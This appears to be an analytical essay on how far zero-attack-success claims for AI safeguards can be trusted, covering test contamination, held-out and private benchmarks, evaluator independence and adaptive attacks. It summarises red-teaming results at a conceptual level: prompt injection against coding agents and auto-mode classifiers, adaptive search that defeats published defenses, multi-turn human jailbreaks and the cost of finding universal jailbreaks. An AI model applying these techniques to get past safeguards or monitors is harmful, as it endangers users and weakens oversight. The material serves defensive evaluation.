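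Yet the models ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the old ones. Later models also lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did, whereas they should have lost more if researchers had merely fitted them to the old images. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test to about 1.1. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the new candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

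*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared public scores with final scores in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One exception is a physics competition about the Higgs boson, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The team in first place on the public leaderboard had tuned its settings semi-automatically to the public score, and it finished eighth on the final test.

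The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives two partial reasons why so much reuse of test sets did so little harm. Competing models make similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements, which resembles the Ladder. Blum and Hardt make the same point about analysts who use the holdout set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best.

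These reasons apply only partly to security. Versions of one filter also resemble one another, which limits the effect of selection. But luck matters far more in a small test, and JailbreakBench has 100 misuse requests, compared with more than 10,000 images in the ImageNet test. A safety test also usually has two outcomes, whereas image classification has many classes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that fitting to a reused test is harder when there are many classes. The paper itself found no harm from tuning in about 60% of the runs it examined. Filter developers can also block known attacks one by one, which has no real equivalent for photographs.

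The larger difficulty is that these results are reassuring only about rankings. The best ImageNet model was still among the best on the new images, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. This gives some support to a developer who claims that one filter is better than another. But a claim of zero successful attacks is about absolute performance, and in the image studies every model's accuracy fell, even though fitting to the test was probably not the cause.

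Young's guard models ranked very differently on the two sets of prompts. Across the nine models with published results on both sets, the rank correlation is only about 0.1, and Qwen3Guard fell from first to fifth. This could be a sign of fitting, but the share of harmless prompts changed so much between the sets that this change alone could have caused it.

### Checks a developer can publish

The first thing to ask for is a list of everything that shaped the system, including the data used to set thresholds and choose versions, because a statement about training data alone can miss other data that shaped it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a training method that, combined with another, brought the harmfulness score on JailbreakBench requests to zero under three of four attacks. They checked their training prompts against the attack prompts. But their method also uses 300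 AdvBench prompts to locate the model's internal signals for harm and refusal, and they report no check of those prompts against JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench took 18 of its requests from AdvBench. If the 300 were a random sample of AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would include about ten of those 18.

Here the omission probably matters little. Removing contaminated prompts can't change a count of zero, but it does shrink the test, so without the 18 requests the upper bound for a single attack would rise from 2.95% to about 3.6%. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) did this check properly. It found 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts in its safety training data, but 196 of 1,000 from the BeaverTails benchmark, and recalculated the BeaverTails results on the prompts that did not overlap.

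An overlap audit detects only the kind of copying it is designed to detect. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) searched its training data for text from its benchmarks and found no shared sequences of ten words or more. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, and the paper claims no more than that. Górski and colleagues likewise say that their exact-match check does not establish independence. Such a check misses translations, so a filter could be trained on the English originals of Gadzi Język and still show no overlap with the Polish prompts. *StepGuard* used embeddings, which can catch rewordings, and found that at least 99.7% of test instructions had no training example with a similarity of 0.90 or more. None of these audits would reveal whether developers had studied the test's style or picked the version with the best score.

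New prompts can expose fitting by any of the five routes if the developer has not seen them and they are comparable to the original test prompts. They gradually lose this value once the developer starts reacting to the results.

The remaining check is a log of every test run, with the date, the version, the score, whether the developers read the failures, and what they changed afterwards. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If a developer had tried 10,000 versions of a filter on 100 prompts and one version had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 11.5% after correcting for the number of versions tried, instead of 2.95%. If the log showed that the developers had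 read the failures and written rules against them, even 11.5% would be too low, and they would need new prompts.

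## What a held-out test is held out from

A developer who has written rules against every known failure needs new prompts to test the system, and testers usually call a test made of such prompts "held out". A held-out test is one whose material had no influence on the system's design, training or selection. Few tests fully meet that definition, because a test has several parts and the developer may have seen some of them before. Anyone who calls a test held out should therefore state which part of the test was new and which part of the developer's work it was held out from.

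Suppose the developer of the homework tutor trained it to refuse requests for the answer to question 4, including requests for a play in which a teacher reads the answer aloud. A tester could make a new test in at least six ways.

| What the tester keeps separate | A new test for the tutor |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | The same requests and the same trick, in sentences the developer has never seen |
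| Harmful aims | Requests for something else the tutor shouldn't provide, such as a finished essay |
| Attack techniques | A trick the developer hasn't trained against, such as a forged note from the head teacher |
| The model the attacks were developed on | Tricks that the tester worked out on another school's tutor |
| Time | Tricks that pupils invented after the developer finished the tutor |
| People | Tricks from testers who had no contact with the developer |

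Each kind of separation supports a different conclusion. If the tutor refuses newly worded requests for a play, it hasn't merely memorized the old sentences, but it may still comply when shown the forged note. Similarly, the model R2D2 was trained against GCG and withstood it on every standard HarmBench request, but PAIR succeeded on more than half of those requests.

Unlike the changes in the other rows, using attacks developed on another model tends to make a test easier for the system, because nobody has fitted them to its weaknesses. New wording, aims or techniques tend to make the test harder, because the system's developer hasn't prepared for them. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in public contests run by the testing company Gray Swan also worked on other models. That range doesn't show how many attacks a tester would find by working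 on those other models directly.

Separation in time is the easiest kind for an outsider to check, since a prompt written after training ended can't have been in the training data. But the prompt must also have been written after the last change to any part of the system, including its filters. Separation between people is the hardest kind to establish, because a developer who has never seen a test may have hired someone who helped write it, or may have discussed what a typical attack looks like with the people who wrote it.

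### Tests that are only partly held out

Suppose a tester writes 500 new harmful requests and puts each into ten jailbreak templates from the web, all of which the developer has trained on. The requests and the 5,000 finished prompts are new, but the techniques are not. If no attack succeeds, that is good evidence that the system handles those ten templates whatever the request, but no evidence about an eleventh. Even if the ten templates had been new to the developer and a random sample of all templates, the sample size for generalizing to other templates would be ten, not 5,000. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of templates that would succeed would then be 26%.

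A developer that submits many versions of its system to a private test set can't train on the prompts, because it never sees them, but it can keep whichever version scores best. The set is then held out from training but not from selection, so its scores need the same correction for the number of versions as scores on a public benchmark.

A held-out test doesn't have to be secret. A public benchmark is held out from any system that was finished before the benchmark appeared, while a secret test is not held out if the developer's own staff wrote it and studied the system's failures on it. Secrecy is useful because it gives outsiders a reason to believe the developer didn't use the test, without relying on the developer's word.

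Anthropic kept its browser test out of training, but its staff could still see it. VentureBeat reports that the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes an internal browser evaluation with 129 environments, and the July card for Opus 5 also has 129. If these are the same environments, Anthropic's staff could have known how the earlier model failed in them before they finished the later one. The professional red-teamers could refine their attacks, so the attacks may have been new even if the environments were not.

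### How current benchmarks keep material back

Mazeika and colleagues divide HarmBench's 510 harmful requests into a validation set of 100, which developers may use while they work, and a test set of 410. They forbid tuning an attack or a defense on the test requests or on any request with the same meaning. But anyone can download the test set, so a reader has to trust that the developer followed this rule.

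The same principle applies to the judge, since a developer can fit a system to a judge's mistakes. HarmBench therefore has a second judge for use during development, built on a different model and trained on half as much data. Mazeika and colleagues compared both judges with human labels. The development judge made 51 errors and the test judge made 41, and 26 of the errors were the same. They consider the two judges distinct enough, but a developer could have found and exploited well over half of the test judge's errors by using the development judge.

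AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, has two sets of 12,000 prompts each, a practice set for developers and an official set for grading (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request, but it keeps the official set confidential.

MLCommons drew the practice and held-out prompts at random from the same pool, so neither set should be harder except by luck. If 2% of a system's responses broke the rules and the prompts were independent, luck would produce a gap of more than about 0.35 percentage points between the sets only one time in twenty. A system that does clearly better on the practice prompts has therefore probably been fitted to them. Young's comparison of guard models on public and new prompts did not match the two sets in this way, so a gap there is harder to interpret.

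Drawing both sets from one pool also limits what the official set can show. The same three suppliers wrote the prompts for both. They could write several variants of one prompt, and the random draw could have put one variant in each set. Both sets also use the same two user types, one who asks outright and one who tries a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues note that neither represents an expert attacker. The official prompts are therefore held out in their wording, but a developer who studies the practice set can learn their topics, tone and tricks.

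MLCommons tries to cover the rest with rules. Developers may not tune a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and the system they advertise must have the same safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental violation can bring a permanent ban. MLCommons also hides the makeup of its judge, because a developer with a copy could install it as a filter and score perfectly even if the system weren't perfectly safe.

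Developers don't know which attacks MLCommons chose for its newer jailbreak benchmark, how it implemented them, or which requests it paired them with, so they can't tune a system to that selection. But Maple and colleagues took all the attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer who trains against every jailbreak in the literature will have trained against many of them. If no attack in the benchmark succeeded, that would be good evidence that a system resists known techniques but weak evidence that it resists new ones.

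Gray Swan publishes results on 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The attacks come from a wider group of people, through contests in which members of the public attack models without knowing which ones they are. Prizes have totaled over $1 million. In the contest that ended on November 27, 2026, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the hardest of 24 models and 11.4% against the easiest.

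A contest with thousands of outside participants separates the test from the system's builders better than the other three designs do, because the participants are likely to think of tricks that the developer's staff would not. But once the contest is over, its attacks become a less independent test of later models. The developer may find the attacks in its own records or buy them, and the next model may have been trained on them.

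### Two outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic bases its case for making auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, partly on two tests that outside firms held out from it. One found a miss rate of several percent, and the other found no successful attacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier that decides whether to block an action. For two weeks it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier rules about where sensitive data may go and more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

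Apollo next tested the classifier on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 2% helps show whether the new version's gains are due to chance. If a classifier's decisions are partly random, a second run will catch some of the attacks it missed earlier, even if nothing has changed, but it will also miss about as many of those it caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks in the second set, the new version would have caught 60 of those 120 and missed about 18 of the other 880, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

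The fall from 12% to 7% is only partly a held-out result, because it includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. In the example, the held-out miss rate would have fallen from 12% to 7.8%. If it had started at 3%, the same two changes would have raised it slightly, to about 3.4%. Separate before-and-after miss rates for the second set would show whether its rate fell.

Anthropic argues that the hardening generalizes to new attacks, since the company couldn't tune against the second set. That seems right for attacks of the kind Apollo writes. But Apollo supplied both sets, so they probably share techniques, and the retest is better evidence about new examples than about new techniques.

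Trajectory Labs used its 72 prompt injection scenarios to test the whole agent, with ten attempts at each scenario. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data. The firm gave Claude Code version 2.1.205 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same simple browser tools, without the safeguards that each company builds into its own browser extension.

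| System | Attack success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 each |
| Anthropic's latest models without added safeguards | 0.09% (average) | about 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Anthropic gives the percentages, and the counts are calculated from them. Each model must have faced 720 attempts rather than 240, because 19.03% is 137 out of 720 but doesn't match any whole number out of 240. The count of two depends on the assumption that the average without safeguards covers the same three Claude models.

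Without auto mode, about two attempts in 2,160 got through, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. A classifier that missed half of all harmful actions would still have had about a one-in-four chance of stopping both. The result is decent evidence that these Claude models rarely obey planted instructions of this kind, but very weak evidence about how well auto mode works.

Anthropic has better evidence about the classifier, but it is less favorable. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode did far better than the testers, which was the comparison Anthropic wanted, but it still let through about one in nine. Neither this figure nor Apollo's 7% contradicts the zero in the Trajectory Labs test, because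 there the model first had to fall for the attack, whereas in the other two tests the harmful action had already been proposed when the classifier judged it.

The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so that they would be new to every model tested. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also makes the test weaker than one with attacks developed against Opus 5 in auto mode. The attacks weren't feeble, since they worked on GPT-5.6 Sol almost a fifth of the time. But Anthropic worked on prompt injection for months between Opus 4.7 and the newer models, and could have removed the weaknesses these attacks used without ever seeing the scenarios.

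By the time Anthropic published the comparison between companies on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic notes that this could change the results.

### The attack in late August

The day after Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could protect against a malicious software package that an agent installs because the instructions look routine. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 in a more general prompt injection test from Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, which already gave reason to think the zero was specific to the test that produced it.

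On August 26, Johann Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode had worked in 60% to 80% of runs. The samples were small. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley gives three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of another attack. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger did not claim to have measured a general attack success rate, and the figures don't mean that most attacks on auto mode succeed.

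Even 15% is far above the upper bound from the July test. Both results can still be correct, because that bound doesn't apply to someone searching for an attack that works.

The two also differ in what was new to Claude Code. The July scenarios were new to Anthropic, but their attacks had targeted an older model, and all 72 were prompt injections. Rehberger targeted the current product. In an update on August 30, Willison agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The agent's surroundings misled it. Even if every scenario is secret, a test can leave out a technique like this one if the tester defines the category of attack too narrowly.

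Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic considered the behavior to be working as designed. That is consistent with the company's own post, which recommends that users still review high-stakes changes themselves because auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. It is harder to reconcile with a broad reading of the zero, because if an outsider can get harmful code to run while the safeguard is working as intended, the safeguard was never meant to stop everything a user would call an attack.

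Anthropic continued the rollout after the attack, announcing on October 22 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says the data in the August post is specific to Claude Code. Evidence about the other apps has to come from tests of those apps, since they may give the model different tools and expose it to different material.

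### Objections to private tests

The most obvious objection to a private test is that outsiders can't check it. A reader of the Trajectory Labs result can't tell whether the 72 scenarios are realistic or varied, or whether the judge overlooked a successful attack.

Maple and colleagues report that the MLCommons consortium keeps the attack prompts, responses, human labels and scores for its jailbreak benchmark, and makes them available to authorized auditors and researchers. They want verification to be based on retained evidence and independent review, not on developers' word alone. So far, one member organization has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. That can catch programming errors, but the reviewer belongs to the consortium, and MLCommons decides who gets access.

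Publishing a hash of the test set is a partial remedy that doesn't reveal the scenarios. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A tester can publish the fingerprint before the test, and an auditor who later receives the file can recompute it to check that the file hasn't changed. For a claim of zero successful attacks, this would rule out one simple way to cheat, dropping the scenarios where an attack worked. The fingerprint also has to cover the scoring rules and the planned number of attempts, or the tester could change those instead. An auditor can't tell from the fingerprint whether the scenarios were any good or whether the developer had seen them.

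Another objection is that a private test leaks each time someone uses it. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the prompts there. Ghosh and colleagues include this in a register of ways a benchmark can fail, and the remedy they list counts only if the developer never has access to the prompts. That is possible for open-weight models, which testers can run on their own computers. For the commercial models that most people use, the tester has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the prompts or learn from them.

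Scores leak information too, and more detailed scores leak more. AILuminate has five grades, so a developer who sees only the overall grade learns at most 2.3 bits per submission, in the terms Dwork and colleagues use for the reuse of test data. Grades for all twelve hazard categories could reveal up to 28 bits. Giving developers less detail protects the test but makes the results less useful for fixing the system.

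Rotating the test prompts limits both kinds of leakage. MLCommons has reserve prompts for AILuminate that it can move into the official set, and it can check whether any system does worse on them. A system that has seen the old prompts should score lower on the new ones. A lower score could also mean that the new prompts are harder, unless they come from the same pool. But prompts from the same pool share its style, so rotating them does little about a developer who has learned that style.

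The objection that evaluators depend on the companies they test is harder to answer. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation and published the result itself. A firm that wants more work has a reason not to embarrass its client, though that doesn't make the result false. A developer can also commission several tests and publish the best one, which is the same problem as choosing the best of 20 versions of a filter. A reader would need to know whether Anthropic commissioned other prompt injection tests of auto mode, and whether it agreed in advance to publish this one.

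Gray Swan's position is more complicated because it sells to the companies whose models it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and offers safety teams a continuous supply of attack findings for designing safeguards and training models. Gray Swan has an independence policy and may keep the two services strictly separate. But if a developer buys attacks from the same contests that supply a private benchmark, it can learn the benchmark's attack techniques even if the test items stay secret. Anyone who bases a claim on such a benchmark should say whether the developer bought attack data from the evaluator, and from which contests.

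Public institutions can reduce this dependence. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped design a Gray Swan contest on prompt injection. NIST, the US standards agency, describes CAISI as a partner in the resulting research. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also helped design the contest, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so the test was not fully held out from the people who build the models.

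*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The result was unflattering despite the companies' involvement, which is some reassurance about evaluators with commercial ties. However, it is easier to publish a failure that every company shares than a single client's failure.

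Independent funding would go further. A public body or a common fund, rather than the developer, could choose the evaluator, pay for the test and publish the result whatever it was. MLCommons is only partly independent. It is a nonprofit, but it has companies on its board, and it let sponsors of AILuminate choose to have their systems included in the first results. But independent funding alone would not have made the July test of Claude Code more demanding, because an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic could have run the same 72 scenarios, with attacks developed on the same older model, and got the same result of zero.

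## Tests by attackers who adapt to the system

The developer of the homework tutor can test it on every trick that pupils have used so far, but the next pupil will notice which tricks fail and try something else. An attacker chooses a static attack before knowing the system under test, but designs or optimizes an adaptive attack against that particular system. The fifth premise behind a claim of zero successful attacks is that the test attacks were as strong as those the system will meet, and static attacks rarely are.

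Security researchers judge a defense by the strongest feasible attacker, because attackers are free to choose whatever works best. Researchers also assume that this attacker knows how the defense works, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak, and people can learn a lot about a filter by watching what it blocks. Infeasible attacks don't count as weaknesses. For example, anyone could break a good cipher in principle, but the calculation would take longer than anyone can wait.

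### Defenses for image classifiers

Researchers learned this lesson on image classifiers, years before they had chatbots to defend. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual method repeats one small step many times:

new picture = Proj(old picture + α × g)

Here g is the change in the pixels that increases the classifier's error fastest, which the attacker calculates from the classifier's gradient. The number α sets the step size, and Proj moves the picture back toward the original if it has changed too much.

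Some defenses stopped this method by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness. The attack then got stuck and rarely succeeded in tests, although adversarial examples still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They used approximations and averages to work around the useless gradients, and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the classifiers. One of the two remaining defenses trained the classifier on new attacks generated throughout training. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the attacks did not disprove its developers' claims.

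Researchers responded by running adaptive tests of their own. Hardly any new defenses came with such a test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated all 13 of the recent defenses they examined, although almost all had passed an adaptive test. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defenses. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense. Such an attack was adapted to the earlier defense, so reusing it unchanged on a new one is a static test.

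Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a standard minimum test called AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. For example, two attacks that each break a different 30% of the pictures together break 60%. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defense. The two positions are compatible, because AutoAttack can show that a defense is broken but not that it will withstand someone who has studied it.

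### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that evaluations of language model defenses accounted for adaptive attackers less well than image research had a decade earlier. Most developers used a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general attack program with little computing power and without adjusting it to the defense. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses to see what difference adaptation made. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

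The tests used four families of attack, which all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to make new ones.

- **Gradient methods** calculate which changes to the text should help most, as in the attacks on image classifiers. The researchers found these unreliable on text and used them against only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model, which gets a score for each attempt and gradually learns what works against the defense.
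- **Search** has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, in up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People** competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to succeed. They set no tight limit on computing power and checked by hand that the attacks scored as successful had actually worked.

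Two of the three prompting defenses are meant to stop prompt injections. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% with adaptive attacks.

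The low figures are the best cases, though, and the results depend heavily on the underlying model. The table gives the success rates of one fixed attack template and of adaptive search against two models protected by the same defenses.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
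| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A developer could have added any of the seven defenses to that model and truthfully reported zero successful attacks, although the defense would not have caused that result. Adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

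Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness, but their own figures for GPT-5 Mini leave some doubt. The attack success rate was 75% without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. The drop may be a real benefit, but it may also be luck, because they ran the search once per scenario and report that its results vary a lot between runs. Either way, Spotlighting fell far short of stopping every attack.

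The other four defenses did no better. RPO, the third prompting defense, adds an optimized protective prompt, and attacks against it succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers and StruQ retrain the model, and attacks against both succeeded 100% of the time. Data Sentinel hides a secret test phrase to reveal whether planted text has taken control of the model. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attackers got past it every time and made the model perform their chosen task with over 80% accuracy.

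MELON also relies on keeping some information from the attacker. When it protected the open model Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded 95% of the time if the attacking model had the published description of the defense, and still succeeded 76% of the time if it knew nothing about the defense.

### People against automated search

The contestants beat every challenge they received. On a selected subset of 29 scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively in 100%. This comparison favors the contestants, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

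Most submissions failed. Only 0.2% to 0.3% worked against GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by Prompt Sandwiching. Even at that rate, one contestant's success is enough to show everyone else how to get past the defense.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing attack success rates across defenses, because the benchmarks, models and attacks differed. PIGuard had the lowest rate among the detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 71%, but that isn't enough reason to buy it, because it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. A version with an acceptable number of false alarms might stop fewer attacks.

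The search attack also had access to each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service might not reveal. The researchers tested whether the defenses could be broken, not how often ordinary attackers would break them. Their results show that the original near-zero rates did not predict what a determined attacker could do. But most of the 12 defenses were research prototypes or small add-on filters, so the results don't show that every current system would be as easy to break.

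McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, built a pipeline with one filter for requests and another for answers. None of three established attacks succeeded against it on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic harms. The researchers then designed an attack that defeats the pipeline's layers one after another, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests. The filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favored the defender. When the researchers developed the attack on a different pipeline and then transferred it to this one, it still succeeded on 33%.

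In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues tested four defenses by having experienced testers hold conversations of several turns with the defended models. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against two defenses that had reported single-digit success rates for automated, single-message attacks. Against a third, RR, the success rate rose from 5.4% under the best automated attack to 51.7%. The fourth was already weak against automated attacks. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates because the human testers could send several messages and the automated attacks could not, though users of real chatbots can also send several.

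### Are static tests worth running?

These results support a strong argument that a result of zero successful attacks on a static test is worthless. Real attackers adapt, and defenses that stop every static attack often fail against adaptive ones. Models with no defense often fail against them too, so the static result doesn't distinguish strong systems from weak ones. Publishing it may also do harm by persuading customers to rely on a weak system. Nasr and colleagues come close to this view when they warn that a defense is often especially easy to defeat if its developers' only evidence is a score close to zero on public tests.

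Static tests can also rank systems wrongly. The study by Li and colleagues included CYGNET, a commercial defense whose developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded. Six automated attacks together broke the RR defense on 8.3% of requests, so CYGNET looked stronger. But the human testers broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests and RR on 51.7%. The two automated results come from different setups, which weakens the comparison.

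One argument for static tests is that they catch regressions, meaning changes that make a new version worse than the old one. The attacks have to stay the same, because otherwise a change in the result might only reflect a better attacker. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* makes this case for standardized tests, which allow repeatable, like-for-like comparisons.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, describes a test that ran the same set of attacks on two versions of Grok. An expert's selection of attacks exposed ten reusable jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3, and none of them remained in the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas of harm, Grok 4.5 had about as many reusable jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Such a test would show a developer who had worked only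 on biology that the improvement had not spread to other areas.

Another reply is that a robust system must at least pass a static test. An adaptive attacker can always start with the old attacks, so the best adaptive attack succeeds at least as often as the static ones, given the same system, requests and number of attempts. If old attacks succeed 20% of the time, the system has failed, and no expert is needed to confirm it. But a static success rate of zero is little evidence that the system would withstand an adaptive attacker.

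The third reply is that real attackers have limited resources. Many people who try to misuse a chatbot copy a prompt from a forum and give up if it fails, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers. The reply is a fair objection to assuming unlimited computing power, but it only weakly supports the defenses in their study. When search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defense. An attacker could send that many by hand in an afternoon, although finding equally good prompts would take some skill.

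Attackers' limited budgets also protect a system less than they seem to, because once someone publishes a successful attack, others can copy it for free until the developer blocks it.

### What it costs to break a system

If attackers have budgets, a tester could report how much a successful attack costs instead of how often attacks succeed. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, does this for four models. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost roughly as follows:

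cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

Suppose an attacker saves money by trying each candidate attack on eight requests, dropping it if fewer than half succeed, and running about 100 tests only on the rest. If each attempt costs one cent, one candidate in 50 works, and the attacker averages 12 attempts per candidate, the expected cost of finding a working attack is $0.01 × 50 × 12, or $6.

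The candidates came from 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, most of which the researchers adapted from public sources. They combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Random search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278. Neither set of attacks produced one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which are listed on the leaderboard at more than $14,000.

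A buyer learns more from the difference between $58 and $14,000 than from two success rates, and can also see progress that a verdict of "broken" would hide. Davies uses time for the same purpose in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute. Davies's team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The team has broken every model it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would have been the same for both.

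The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24, a simple average that counts minor variants of one trick as separate discoveries. When Timm and colleagues correct for this and model an attacker who looks for just one jailbreak, the cost is $206. For an attacker who skips the quick check on eight requests, it is $954. The four models rank in the same order under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

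The announcement also overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as extracting harmful information in every area tested. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts toward the $58 figure if it is universal in at least one area, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 figure needs the most care because it is a statistical estimate, not an amount someone spent before giving up. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, used the rule of three to estimate how common one could still be among their candidates, and converted that rate into a minimum cost. They give the same minimum, $14,200, for Grok 4.5 in biology, although it was the weakest model overall. The figure mainly reflects the size of the test, so a larger test with no successes would have produced a higher one.

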